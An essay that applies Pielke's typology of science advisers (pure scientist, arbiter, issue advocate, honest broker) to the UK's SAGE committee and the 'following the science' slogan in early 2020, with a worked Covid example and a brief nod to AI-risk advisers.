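# Scientific advisers as honest brokers or issue advocates: Covid-19 advisory bodies and AI safety

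## The four roles and when each is meant to apply

A scientist advising a government may only answer the question a minister has asked, or may urge the minister to pass a particular law. In his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, sorted the ways of advising into four roles: the pure scientist, the science arbiter, the issue advocate and the honest broker of policy options. The Covid-19 pandemic was a hard test of the scheme, because scientists inside and outside government advised on lockdowns with little agreement about what an adviser was supposed to do. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice of role when they advise governments.

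In an April 2007 column, now in a University of Colorado collection, Pielke illustrated the roles with the example of a child with a fever. A doctor acting as a pure scientist publishes a study showing that ibuprofen reduces fevers, which the parents may or may not see. A science arbiter answers when the parents ask how the benefits and risks of ibuprofen compare with those of another drug. An issue advocate hands them a packet of ibuprofen and tells them to give it to the child. An honest broker goes through the available options, starting with waiting, explains the possible consequences of each, and lets the parents choose.

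The arbiter and the broker are easy to confuse because neither recommends a decision, but an arbiter answers factual questions, while a broker sets out options. In *It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping*, a 2022 interview with ALLEA, the European federation of academies, Pielke gives "How many people currently have COVID-19?" as an example of a factual question. His other example, what a government might do to keep the elderly safer, is a question for a broker. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later restatement of the framework, he compares brokers to travel websites, which show customers where they could go without telling them where they should.

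The sociologist Reiner Grundmann objects, in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* (2016), that the name "honest broker" could suggest the other advisers are dishonest. Pielke does not think they are. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015), he calls issue advocacy "a noble calling" and says that what matters in a broker is a commitment to clarifying the range of possible action.

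### Two questions behind the roles

Pielke derives the roles from an adviser's beliefs about democracy and science. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, describes the scheme in a critical review for American Scientist (2008). An adviser may see democracy as a contest between interest groups, in which scientists use their knowledge to support a side, as other advocates do. Pielke names this view after James Madison. Or the adviser may think that experts should first clarify the choices so that others can decide among them, a view Pielke takes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider.

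Some advisers hold the "linear model" of science, in which researchers establish the facts and policy follows from them. Others hold a "stakeholder model", in which the people who will use the research have a say in what is studied, and research for policy is not seen as value-free. Combining the beliefs gives a two-by-two matrix.

| | Linear model: findings flow one way into policy | Stakeholder model: users help shape what scientists study |
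|---|---|---|
| **Madison: interest groups compete** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider: experts clarify the choices** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

A pure scientist sees politics as a contest between groups and research as separate from it, so they publish their findings and leave the groups to fight over them. Someone who sees politics the same way but doesn't believe research is separate would naturally join a group and argue its case, as an issue advocate. A science arbiter wants to help the public choose but thinks science should stick to facts, so they answer factual questions. An honest broker also wants to help the public choose, but thinks research should start from what people need to decide, so they describe possible courses of action.

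The lower row gives experts a lot of power. Grundmann quotes Pielke's claim in the book that "Policy alternatives come from experts", much as a mechanic tells a driver the options for fixing a broken car. Grundmann doubts that only experts bring options into politics. Trade unions, parents and shopkeepers also propose them, and a broker who forgot this would offer fewer options than the public already had.

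### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Pielke argues that the right role depends on the decision. In *Values*, a chapter of the 2007 book, he illustrates this with a thought experiment. About fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to go to the basement. They all want to survive, so information about the tornado's location, speed and strength would more or less settle the argument. The same people must then decide whether to permit abortion in their community. They can learn any amount about fetal development and still disagree, because their values differ.

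*Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell, 2007) reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts between the two. In tornado politics, people use information to assess the alternatives and want a comprehensive analysis, whereas in abortion politics they select information to justify a position they already hold. Pielke doesn't rank one above the other. Problems arise when scientists treat a dispute about values as tornado politics and expect better information to settle it.

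Where people broadly share values and the scientific uncertainty is manageable, Pielke recommends an arbiter if someone needs guidance on a specific decision, and a pure scientist if not. Where values conflict or experts contest the science, the adviser has to choose between narrowing the options as an advocate and widening them as a broker. Uncertainty here means that more than one outcome is consistent with what people expect. It matters even when people agree on their goals, because they may disagree about which mistake they would rather risk. Pielke argues in *The Honest Broker* that further research often increases uncertainty, and that reducing it need not produce political agreement.

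Jasanoff thinks this scheme is too simple. She argues in American Scientist that new knowledge can move a question from one kind of politics to the other, as climate research did when it turned burning carbon from a private habit into something people increasingly see as harmful. She also denies that widening the options always serves the public. Britain's Warnock report of 1984 set a 14-day limit for research on human embryos, and in her view this expert compromise calmed a conflict that more options might have prolonged. The example counts against treating the broker as the best adviser in every conflict over values, though it doesn't refute the distinction between narrowing and widening options.

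Covid was hard to classify from the start. In March 2020, Daniel Sarewitz, who has worked with Pielke on science advice, saw it as close to a tornado. He argued in *Pandemic Science and Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that nearly everyone wanted to prevent deaths and the cause was plain, so uncertain facts were good enough to act on. By June, the social scientist Taylor Dotson had reached a different view. *Radiation Politics in a Pandemic*, his article in The New Atlantis, compared the pandemic to what sheep farmers in Cumbria faced after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Officials told the farmers that restrictions on moving and slaughtering sheep would last three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. Such a danger is real but invisible, the science keeps changing, and people have to live with the rules for years, so officials need their trust as well as their agreement that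 radiation is bad.

The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Sarewitz limited his claim to "fighting COVID itself, rather than fixing the economy", and conceded that the US Senate was already arguing over the economic response. But closing a restaurant both fights the virus and harms the economy. The longer governments kept such measures, the harder it became to separate the shared goal from the disputed harms.

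### Findings, value judgements and stealth advocacy

The test depends on a distinction between findings and value judgements. Findings concern what is true, or what would happen if someone did something, while value judgements concern what matters and how much, such as how to weigh deaths against lost schooling. Evidence can inform value judgements but cannot settle them alone, and a recommendation always needs at least one value judgement.

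Stealth issue advocacy hides that extra ingredient. In a 2007 column in the University of Colorado collection, Pielke defines it as an attempt to narrow the decision-maker's options while claiming to give "purely scientific or technical advice". The adviser claims a place in the left-hand column of the matrix while acting as an advocate. One of Pielke's main examples is the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg questioned environmental pessimism. *Scientific American* ran a set of attacks on the book under the heading "Science Defends Itself". According to *Devaluing Science*, Jonathan Adler's review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, Pielke thought that the attacks were defending a political perspective, and that the magazine would have had far less authority had it said so.

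Pielke worries that if people come to think scientists' conclusions simply follow from their politics, they will stop giving weight to those conclusions, including those of arbiters who took no side. He also expects policy to suffer, because opponents who argue over the quality of the science never get round to discussing what to do. The first concern is a prediction about public opinion, which a case like Lomborg's can illustrate but not test.

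Pielke's accounts of what counts as stealth advocacy don't quite agree. *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (2010) describes scientists who claim to focus on science but "are really seeking to advance a political agenda", which seems to make motive the test. *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015) holds that intent "really doesn't matter", because once a dispute is political enough, one side will take up any bare statement of fact, and stealth advocacy is the result. On that reading, an arbiter can become a stealth advocate because of how other people use a correct answer. Pielke's 2010 example shows how broadly the label can be applied. Jane Lubchenco, then head of the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, had complained of an organised effort to confuse the public about climate change and said, "Our role is to inform people." Pielke accused Lubchenco of denying an obvious wish to persuade. Yet in the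 remarks he quotes, Lubchenco defended findings and asked for no policy, so it is hard to see how they narrowed anyone's choices. The 2007 definition is easier to apply fairly, because an observer can check whether an adviser recommended something and presented the recommendation as a finding.

Scientists aren't the only cause of the problem. Adler points out that some laws encourage it. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers health, it must regulate that pollutant regardless of cost, so anyone who wants or fears regulation has a reason to fight over the finding. Politicians also benefit because they can present a difficult choice as the scientists' answer.

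### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that hospitals admit 500 Covid patients a day, that this number doubles every 10 days, and that the hospitals can admit at most 2,000 a day. If nothing changes, they will reach capacity in 20 days. The health minister wants advice.

The pure scientist estimates the growth rate, publishes the method and goes back to work. Staff in the minister's office may find the paper, but the scientist does not discuss it with them.

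The arbiter answers only the questions it is asked. If the minister asks how long the hospitals have, the arbiter might reply, "Twenty days, if the doubling time stays at 10 days. The data would also fit a doubling time of 8 or 13 days, so it could be anywhere from 16 to 26 days." If the minister asks whether closing schools would slow the growth, the arbiter gives an estimate and says how sure it is, but leaves the minister to decide whether to close them.

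An issue advocate might publicly call for closing schools and bars because they think keeping hospitals open to everyone is worth a month of lost lessons. Another advocate, looking at the same epidemic curve, might argue just as openly for keeping schools open and accepting more risk in the hospitals.

The honest broker brings a page of options. To keep the sums simple, suppose that each one takes effect at once.

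| Option | When admissions reach capacity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | Day 20 | Hospitals turn patients away after that |
| Double capacity to 4,000 a day | Day 30 | Other patients wait for staff and beds |
| Close bars and limit gatherings, so that doubling takes 20 days | Day 40 | Businesses and workers lose income |
| Close schools as well, so that admissions stop rising | Not while the measures last | Children lose schooling, parents lose working time |

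The broker might point out that doubling the beds gains only ten days, which the minister may not have expected. The broker then leaves the choice to the minister.

The stealth advocate says, "The data show that schools must close on Monday. That isn't my opinion, it's the science." But the data only give a date, with a range around it. Saying that schools must close also assumes that an overloaded hospital is worse than closed schools and that no other option in the table is acceptable, and the adviser hasn't told the minister about either assumption. An adviser who dislikes restrictions can do the same by saying that the doubling time is too uncertain to justify any, but the gap between day 16 and day 26 doesn't determine how much risk a country should take.

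Under Pielke's test, the two questions call for different roles. Nearly everyone wants the hospitals to cope, so the date is a question for an arbiter. The choice between the rows is closer to abortion politics because each would burden different people, so the minister needs an honest broker or several open advocates.

The arbiter and the broker are both less neutral than the example makes them look. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) that advisers cannot accept even a factual claim without asking what it will be used for. If advisers wrongly conclude that children pass the virus to adults, ministers may close schools unnecessarily, while the opposite mistake lets the virus spread through classrooms. How much evidence is enough depends on which error is worse. The philosopher Gregor Betz, whom Pamuk discusses, would have advisers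 report the uncertainty and leave the weighing to others. That works well for the doubling time, where giving the minister a range does no harm. Pamuk says it works less well when ministers and the public need a simple summary and somebody has to decide which unlikely outcomes to leave out.

The broker has to choose which options to present. Grundmann notes that real brokers select options and suggest courses of action. The table above has no row for paying infected people to stay at home or for shielding the old. A minister who relied on the table would have had fewer options to choose from without knowing it. Pielke accepts part of this criticism. In his column, he quotes Jasanoff's judgement that the idea of advisers keeping to purely scientific issues "seems fundamentally misconceived".

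### Ideal types, and why committees

Pielke presents the roles as ideal types. In the book's opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, he writes that "the real world rarely conforms to such distinctions". Advisers come closer to some roles than to others. Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, because funders usually expect research to be useful.

One person can also hold several roles. In 2015 Pielke was campaigning for a carbon tax and for reform of FIFA, football's governing body, while helping a committee of the US National Research Council with arbitration and brokering. Pannell, looking back on his own work with policymakers, found he had played all four roles "without hardly being aware" of the shifts. So it is usually most useful to ask which role an adviser took on a given occasion, and whether they told their audience.

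Arbitration and brokering are hard to do alone because experts read the evidence differently, everybody has biases, and hardly anyone knows enough to describe how a lockdown affects viruses, schools and wages. Pielke would therefore give both jobs to committees, preferably authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. The Swiss portal naturalsciences.ch gives Switzerland's Covid-19 taskforce as an example of an arbiter. However, Pielke says in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that authoritative advisory bodies sometimes become advocates, and that this became a big issue during Covid.

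Pielke thinks the public can do without an honest broker if advocacy groups together already cover the options. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, goes further and prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who takes a side openly but tries to help solve the shared problem.

### What a crisis changes

An emergency leaves less time to compare options. If daily admissions double every 10 days, they rise from 500 to about 810 in the week advisers spend comparing them. Pielke allows for this in his story of the sick child, whose parents may ask the doctor to do whatever is needed without consulting them if the child is close to death. The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a similar allowance for governments in *Science and policy in extremis* (2021). He calls advice "normatively light" if it recommends no specific option and "normatively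 heavy" if it does. He argues that advisers should give light advice in normal times, so that voters can hold politicians to account, but that an emergency can justify heavy advice. However, the parents in Pielke's story knowingly hand over the decision and want the same thing, whereas a government that lets its advisers decide on school closures acts for people who want different things.

Governments also tend to hear from fewer advisers in a crisis. Weinkle (2022) observes in *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response* that governments tend to centralise power and that the line between advising and deciding blurs. Cairney (2021) writes in *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* that British ministers relied on a few senior scientists and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), and ignored or shut out many other sources. When so few people have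 access, an option that none of them raises may never reach the minister.

An arbiter answers the questions a government chooses to ask, so if ministers ask only about hospital beds, the advisers can answer every question well and never address schooling. A broker would have to go beyond those questions, and few advisers knew whether they were allowed to. Drawing on a comparison of almost 20 countries, Pielke (2023) reports in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* that people seldom asked during the pandemic whether advisers should answer questions, set their own, argue for one course or present several. He wants governments to state the advisers' role in each advisory body's terms of reference.

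Politicians under pressure have reasons to leave the matter vague. Freedman (2020) writes in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency* that claiming to follow the experts sounds wiser than relying on intuition and offers some cover if things go wrong. He thinks ministers should question advice more closely, especially when it is welcome. Some advisers disliked providing this cover. In *Following the science?*, an interview study of scientists on government advisory boards in five European countries, one in the Netherlands recalled the prime minister saying that he did what the board said. The scientist found the remark "very unpleasant" because it made the board responsible for what was "simply a political choice".

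## The UK's SAGE in early 2020 and the claim to be guided by the science

British ministers relied on their scientists much as the Dutch prime minister did, although their committee, SAGE, was only supposed to answer questions. Its chairs convene it for a particular emergency and invite experts who suit the problem. During Covid the chairs were Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England.

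In principle, a civil servant in the Cabinet Office sent SAGE a question on behalf of ministers. Sub-groups of specialists gathered the evidence. SPI-M-O, for example, compared and combined epidemic models, while SPI-B studied how people would behave. SAGE discussed their papers and agreed a statement of what the science showed. Vallance and Whitty then took this to ministers, often going straight from SAGE to COBR, the government's crisis committee.

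SAGE's Covid-19 operation was far larger than its designers had planned for. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its report on government decision-making, *Core decision-making and political governance*. According to the report, SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists took part in or contributed to its work (Hallett, 2025). Most were not paid for it.

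Formally, SAGE was close to Pielke's science arbiter. Its advice was "limited to scientific matters", and the Government Office for Science, which runs its secretariat, told the Inquiry that SAGE's role was to advise decision-makers and never to tell them what to do. The arrangement worked as intended in June 2020, when SAGE advised that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart, and that this estimate was very uncertain. Ministers weighed that risk against the survival of shops and restaurants, and relaxed the two-metre rule.

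But an arbiter only answers the questions it is asked. That summer ministers decided to subsidise restaurant meals through the Eat Out to Help Out scheme without consulting SAGE or Vallance. The Government Office for Science argues that objecting afterwards would have overstepped the line between adviser and elected politician. If so, an arbiter can do its job properly and still have no influence on a decision that affects the epidemic.

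SAGE's own guidance allowed it to do more than this. Robert Evans, a sociologist at Cardiff University, quotes the guidance in *SAGE advice and political decision-making* (2021), a study of the committee's first two months. It also invites SAGE to propose technical solutions and to set out the scientific pros and cons of options that others have identified, which goes some way towards brokering. Evans found that in early 2020 SAGE put most of its effort into the first item on the guidance's list, understanding the virus.

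### January to 23 March 2020

Evans compared the minutes of SAGE's 18 meetings up to 23 March with the government's ten press conferences and briefings over the same period, and did not interview anyone. His method shows the latest date by which the government must have known something, but Vallance and Whitty may have told ministers earlier in private.

When SAGE first met, on 22 January, its members thought the virus probably passed between people but didn't know how easily. They could not say whether they would need to meet again. By 28 January they had estimates from China that each infected person infected two or three others and that cases doubled every three to four days. They also borrowed a "reasonable worst case" from the government's plans for pandemic flu. This planning tool describes the worst that could realistically happen and was not meant as a prediction.

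In early February SAGE began judging possible measures by whether they could delay the epidemic by a month, which would give the National Health Service (NHS) time to prepare and move the peak out of winter. Evans notes that in doing so SAGE was already assuming a large British epidemic. At the same time, the modellers warned that accurate estimates for the UK would arrive weeks rather than days after outbreaks had become widespread, so waiting for firm numbers would mean waiting until the virus had spread. Yet on 20 February SAGE still thought it "essential" to establish what surveillance could detect before considering measures to reduce spread.

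Five days later the committee discussed closing schools and universities, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and social distancing. Evans calls this the first official consideration of such measures, though the Government Office for Science traces work on them back to January. SAGE had little confidence in the models but concluded that more work was unlikely to change the results soon, so ministers would have to decide using the results they had.

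In the worst case that SAGE reviewed on 27 February, 80% of the population would catch the virus and 1% of those infected would die. The minutes include the percentages but not the total, which Evans calculated as 480,000 deaths in a population of about 60 million. SAGE thought that all the measures together might stop the epidemic growing, but that a large second epidemic would follow once they ended. It called the choice between starting with strict measures and starting with gentle ones "a political decision".

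Boris Johnson, the prime minister, launched an action plan on 3 March and told most people to go about their "business as usual". By then the modellers thought the virus was very probably spreading within the UK. On 5 March SAGE saw "currently no scientific grounds for moving away from containment", meaning tracing individual cases, although it supported starting to isolate people with symptoms and their households within a week or two. By 10 March it thought the UK had 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was four to five weeks behind Italy.

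The advice changed over the following weekend. On 13 March, SAGE realised that its data were five to seven days old and that the UK's epidemic was more advanced than it had thought. On 16 March it considered new modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, in which critically ill patients would outnumber beds by at least eight to one, even with the measures then under discussion. SAGE asked for more social distancing as soon as possible and, on 18 March, for school closures. Schools and pubs closed on 20 March, and on 23 March Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

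Several of the assumptions behind the earlier advice turned out to be wrong, some too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Birch finds that SAGE assumed people could keep up restrictions for only about 13 weeks, and that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive in time. On those assumptions, suppressing the virus completely would only postpone the disaster until autumn, so moderate measures looked better. SAGE was too optimistic in early March, when it used a doubling time of four to six days, longer than its own January estimate for China, and expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.

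Small differences in doubling time have large effects over three weeks. Infections grow 11-fold in 21 days if they double every six days, and 38-fold if they double every four. Birch cites an estimate that total infections in England rose from under 20,000 on 2 March to 1.74 million on 23 March. That is about a hundredfold increase, with infections doubling roughly every three days. At that speed, waiting a week multiplies infections by five.

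Evans blames ministers more than scientists. He argues that both groups set a very high standard for usable knowledge, but that it was up to the government to ask for a different kind of advice, such as the risks of acting on each of several possible trajectories. The Government Office for Science agrees that if February was "lost", the scientific advice was not the reason. It points to an official table of 8 March listing measures that together came close to a lockdown. The Office is defending its own record, but it also reports Vallance's admission that SAGE had been "trying to be too precise" about the best moment to act. Most witnesses who told the Inquiry that the measures came too late thought they were late by days rather than weeks, given what people knew at the time.

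### Guessing what ministers would accept

John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine who sat on SAGE, gave the Inquiry another explanation for the delay. He said the modelling group had taken too long to work out in detail what a lockdown would do, and his reason was political: "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". He thought the group should have spent more time on such measures in early March.

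Hallett traces this caution to the government, which had not told its advisers what it was trying to achieve or what it would rule out. Edmunds described Vallance and Whitty as "scrupulous" about not repeating to SAGE what they heard in government, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them to guess at ministers' wishes. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) recounts what MPs heard from researchers at Liverpool and Oxford, who had interviewed people on both sides. The researchers described a circular conversation in which policymakers would ask "what should we do?" and the scientists would reply by asking what the policymakers wanted to achieve.

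An arbiter who guesses what ministers will accept is still an arbiter in one respect. Edmunds and his colleagues were not campaigning against lockdown, and they had to choose which policies to study because a modelling group cannot examine every one in detail in a fortnight. Politicians can also legitimately rule out an option, in which case the advisers answer a narrower question and everyone knows that the politicians narrowed it.

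Here, though, nobody in government had told the modellers that lockdown was ruled out. They judged for themselves what was politically possible, without any special expertise in the subject, and their judgement influenced which policies they studied. The effect on ministers was similar to that of advocacy, since they had less analysis of lockdown than of the other options. This was also hard for them to notice, because a minister who read the papers in early March would have seen little detailed work on lockdown and could reasonably have supposed that the scientists thought it a poor idea. The modellers had stopped being pure arbiters without telling anybody, perhaps without noticing it themselves, although it would be unfair to call this stealth advocacy under Pielke's 2007 definition, because they weren't recommending anything. They could have corrected the problem with one sentence in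 a paper saying that they had not examined a full lockdown because they assumed the government would not consider it.

Birch found a similar guess in the minutes of 11 February, where SAGE recorded that it was "not possible" to expand testing capacity for Covid in time for the next winter. This judgement about laboratories took for granted that the government would not make testing a national priority, but the government did so within months. Birch recommends that advisers who think something is politically impossible state that judgement openly, so that ministers can correct it.

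### When advice becomes a recommendation

Birch also traces how SAGE's advice gradually became more forceful, and he distinguishes three forms of advice. Advisers can describe the probable effects of each option without making a recommendation, recommend a goal and leave ministers to choose among several ways of reaching it, or recommend one course of action. Only the last two require advisers to take a view about which goals are worth pursuing.

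| Date in 2020 | What the advisers wrote | Form of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Using only some of the measures would lower the peak and make an autumn wave less likely | Describes effects, recommends nothing |
| 9 March | Using only some of the measures "would be ideal" | Recommends a goal, leaves the measures open |
| 16 March | Ferguson's team: suppression is "the only viable strategy" | Recommends one course |
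| 18 March | SAGE: the evidence "now supports" closing schools nationally | Recommends one course, as Birch reads it |

In its draft of 4 March, SAGE still stressed, in an underlined sentence, that it was not recommending any measure or package. Birch wants advisers to drop this restraint in an emergency, for two reasons. He finds it hard to imagine a politician taking a step as drastic as closing every school before a scientific adviser has recommended it. And ministers who receive only "if this, then that" statements may conclude that nothing is urgent.

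His other reason concerns what he calls mixed judgements, which depend on both values and technical facts. One of these was whether to start with strict measures and relax them, or start with mild ones and tighten them. SAGE treated the choice as political and left it to ministers, but it depended partly on how epidemics behave, which ministers were poorly placed to judge.

The more forceful advice creates what Birch calls an accountability gap. A scientist who tells the government to close schools has decided that full hospitals are worse than lost lessons, and voters cannot remove the scientist if they disagree. Birch would tolerate this when a large part of the population is in immediate danger, provided that ministers keep a veto and, ideally, decide when the emergency rules begin. In March 2020, Ferguson's team made a recommendation of its own accord, the modelling group endorsed it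 the same day, and SAGE followed, without ministers having decided that the emergency rules should begin.

The history supports Birch's proposal less than it first seems to. SAGE's first recommendation, on 9 March, was for moderate measures and against full suppression. If SAGE had given this advice as a single firm instruction a week earlier, ministers would have had even more reason to hold back. Birch acknowledges this and says his proposal concerns the form of advice, while better content needs other reforms. One of these is that advisers should describe the circumstances in which everyone would bitterly regret having followed their advice. On 9 March, that would have meant warning ministers that a moderate strategy might lead to tens of thousands of deaths that earlier suppression could have prevented. Ministers could then have asked how likely that was.

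On 18 March, SAGE supported closing schools "to prevent NHS intensive care capacity being exceeded". Protecting the NHS was already the government's declared aim, so the advice can also be read as an arbiter's answer about how to achieve a goal set by the people entitled to set it. But the decision also required someone to weigh hospital beds against children's education, which SAGE did not do.

### How much evidence is enough

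Even an adviser who recommends nothing may be making value judgements. Evidence almost never makes a claim certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough. Pamuk argued that this decision depends on whether it would be worse to accept a false claim or reject a true one. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

A little algebra makes the argument clearer. Let *p* be the probability that hospitals will be overwhelmed unless the government acts today. Let *B* be the extra harm of failing to act if they would be, and *A* the harm of acting if they would not. Acting does less harm on average when

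*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

Suppose overwhelmed hospitals would be nine times as bad as a needless lockdown. Then the government should lock down once the probability that hospitals will otherwise be overwhelmed passes 1/10. If the two would be equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 1/2. Two ministers who weigh these harms differently could therefore accept the same estimate of 30% and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake about the science. An adviser who waits until they are 95% sure before reporting that hospitals are in danger is in effect using a threshold that makes sense only if a needless lockdown would be 19 times as bad as overwhelmed hospitals.

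According to SAGE's minutes, the committee saw no scientific grounds on 5 March for moving away from containment, and the country stayed with containment. On 13 March it found "no strong scientific grounds" either to hasten or to delay household isolation, but this time it concluded that isolation should start as soon as practically possible. Evans noticed that a shortage of evidence had been a reason to wait in the earlier meetings and was now a reason to go ahead. New data had arrived in between, so the scientists had some cause to change their minds. But data alone cannot settle which side has to prove its case, because that depends on which mistake one fears more.

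Betz gives the best reply, which is that the adviser should report *p*, with its uncertainty, and let ministers supply *A* and *B*. SAGE had ways to do this and sometimes used them. The Government Office for Science cites SAGE's ranges for the reproduction number (how many people each case infects), its careful use of words such as "could", and its statements labelled as high or moderate confidence. Hallett found that SAGE used the labels only occasionally. Whitty agreed that it should have had the discipline from the beginning to separate high from low confidence.

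The reply is strong, and SAGE came close to following it in February 2020. The modellers reported on 17 February that they disagreed about whether the virus was already spreading in the UK. On 25 February SAGE told ministers that its confidence was low and would not improve soon, but they still waited. The difficulty here was that ministers had not chosen a threshold, rather than that scientists had secretly chosen one. An instruction to follow the science did not help ministers choose.

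Reporting confidence also assumes that ministers understand what they receive. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson had struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times", and he told the Inquiry that the prime minister was not unique. A politician who can't picture how quickly a 10% risk becomes a 50% risk is badly placed to set the threshold, so the adviser has to explain far more than a number. Reporting confidence also doesn't help with the lockdown that the modellers were slow to examine, because advisers can't attach a confidence rating to work they haven't done.

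So the argument from inductive risk limits the arbiter's role but doesn't rule it out. Advisers who report probabilities and say what they left out can hand over most of the weighing, but not all of it, because they still decide what to study and when an estimate is good enough to report.

### "Following the science"

Ministers described this arrangement to the public as "following the science". Some version of that claim appeared in 15 of the 30 press conferences that the government held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance thought ministers meant to show that they were listening to the evidence. Arlene Foster, then First Minister of Northern Ireland, called the idea "something of a comfort blanket for society".

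The claim to be guided by the science made SAGE look like the decision-maker when its role was that of an arbiter. SAGE could estimate how many infections a measure would prevent, but ministers had to decide whether that benefit was worth the lost income and schooling. When a minister said the decision followed the science, listeners heard about the estimate and the decision but not how one had been weighed against other concerns to reach the other, and they could easily conclude that the scientists had done the weighing. The press conferences strengthened this impression. Dame Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, pointed out that scientists stood beside the politicians, while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. SAGE had no economic counterpart, and the government did not publish the economic advice it received.

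Some advisers suspected that the effect was deliberate. The Liverpool and Oxford researchers told MPs that several advisers they had interviewed feared ministers were shifting responsibility for hard decisions onto them. One recalled a senior government adviser asking the scientists what the prime minister needed to say and writing down the answer, including details such as "you can't go to the pub".

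The slogan may have affected the decisions as well as how people saw them. Evans argues that a government which promises to follow the science commits itself to waiting until the evidence supports a course of action. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis*, which draws on interviews with officials and SAGE members, similarly concludes that looking to scientists for judgements that only politicians can make helped to delay the first lockdown. Neither work can show what ministers would have done under a different slogan, but the explanation fits the minutes, in which SAGE called the main choice political at a time when ministers were calling their policy scientific.

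Whitty later described the phrase as "a misunderstanding, and potentially a misleading one", since ministers were rightly also weighing economic, social and political matters. Vallance told the Inquiry that ministers had chosen their words badly, because the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". He also thought some people had wanted to hide behind the science. Johnson said that he had seen the limits of the "mantra" after talking to Whitty on 28 February 2020, because many decisions would involve moral dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. If so, he understood the problem more than two weeks before the series of press conferences at which ministers repeated the phrase. Hallett notes that the government's communications did not reflect his insight.

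Two people defended the phrase to the Inquiry. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, did not accept that the phrase made scientists bear too much responsibility, because they offered advice "which politicians then considered and then took a decision". That may well describe what happened in Belfast, but the complaint is about what the public could see, and Northern Ireland's executive did not publish its own scientific advice. Jason Leitch, Scotland's National Clinical Director, said, "It was true to say that we were following the science."

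Leitch has a point about timing. In London too, from 16 March onwards, ministers acted within days on most of SAGE's recommendations. But they did not always follow the advice. On 19 March Johnson said that the country could "turn the tide within the next 12 weeks", although SAGE had repeatedly warned of a second wave once restrictions ended. Even when a policy matches the advice, someone has still decided that its benefits outweigh its harms. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, said she grew uncomfortable with the phrase. In April 2020 she told the public that the science would "never be exact" and that her government would have to make careful judgements, which shows that a politician could explain this during the crisis.

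MPs on the Science and Technology Committee were at first satisfied "for the most part" that the line between adviser and decision-maker had held. Their January 2021 report based this partly on how often newspapers reported SAGE scientists disagreeing with the government. The same report includes the evidence about the pub. Public disagreement shows that advisers and government are separate, but it doesn't show whether the line held in the many decisions on which they seemed to agree.

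That October, the House of Commons Health and Social Care and Science and Technology Committees gave a much harsher verdict in *Coronavirus* (2021). The MPs ranked the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing, together with the advice behind them, among the most important public health failures in the country's history (Medical Xpress, 2021). *Lack of adequate data and over-reliance on mathematical models*, an article in Research Professional News, quotes their finding that the UK "followed the wrong policy" for three months. They criticised ministers for failing to question their scientists, but also found significant error in the scientific advice itself. *Sage needs more disciplinary and geographic diversity, say MPs* (Times Higher Education, 2021) reports their conclusion that ministers should act quickly early in a crisis rather than wait for scientific certainty.

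The MPs' best-known charge was "groupthink". Independent SAGE's *Statement On The House Of Commons Report* quotes the passage, in which the MPs blame a consensus between official advisers and the government for closing both to other countries' approaches. Independent SAGE, the rival group that Sir David King convened in spring 2020, had an interest in this finding and welcomed it. The Government Office for Science rejects the charge and cites the modellers' motto, "tell me why I am wrong". Both accounts could be true, because scientists can argue fiercely about the reproduction number while all assuming that the public will not tolerate restrictions for more than 13 weeks.

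Hallett thought SAGE provided high-quality advice under great pressure, but she endorsed two criticisms of the government's claim to be guided by the science. The first is that it implied scientific advice alone was driving decisions, which obscured ministers' responsibility for balancing that advice against other considerations. The second is that it implied there was one settled scientific view. SAGE's statements condensed a range of opinion, and the evidence kept changing, so people were confused when policy changed with it. The public also could not check which science the government was following, because SAGE's minutes were secret until the end of May 2020.

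Hallett suggests "informed by the science" instead. The Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, said he had preferred that wording at the time. It is better because it leaves room for a decision, though she concedes that it still doesn't mention the other things ministers must weigh. A minister who wanted to be clear could name them: "The scientists expect closing schools to slow the epidemic. We have decided that this is worth the harm to children's education, and you can hold us to account for it."

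### Abuse of the advisers

Some people who thought the scientists had imposed the restrictions abused or attacked them. In June 2021 two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, told the Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and that police had asked them to leave their home for a few days. In a late 2021 press survey of government Covid advisers, cited by the Government Office for Science, three quarters reported significant abuse, from online attacks to death threats.
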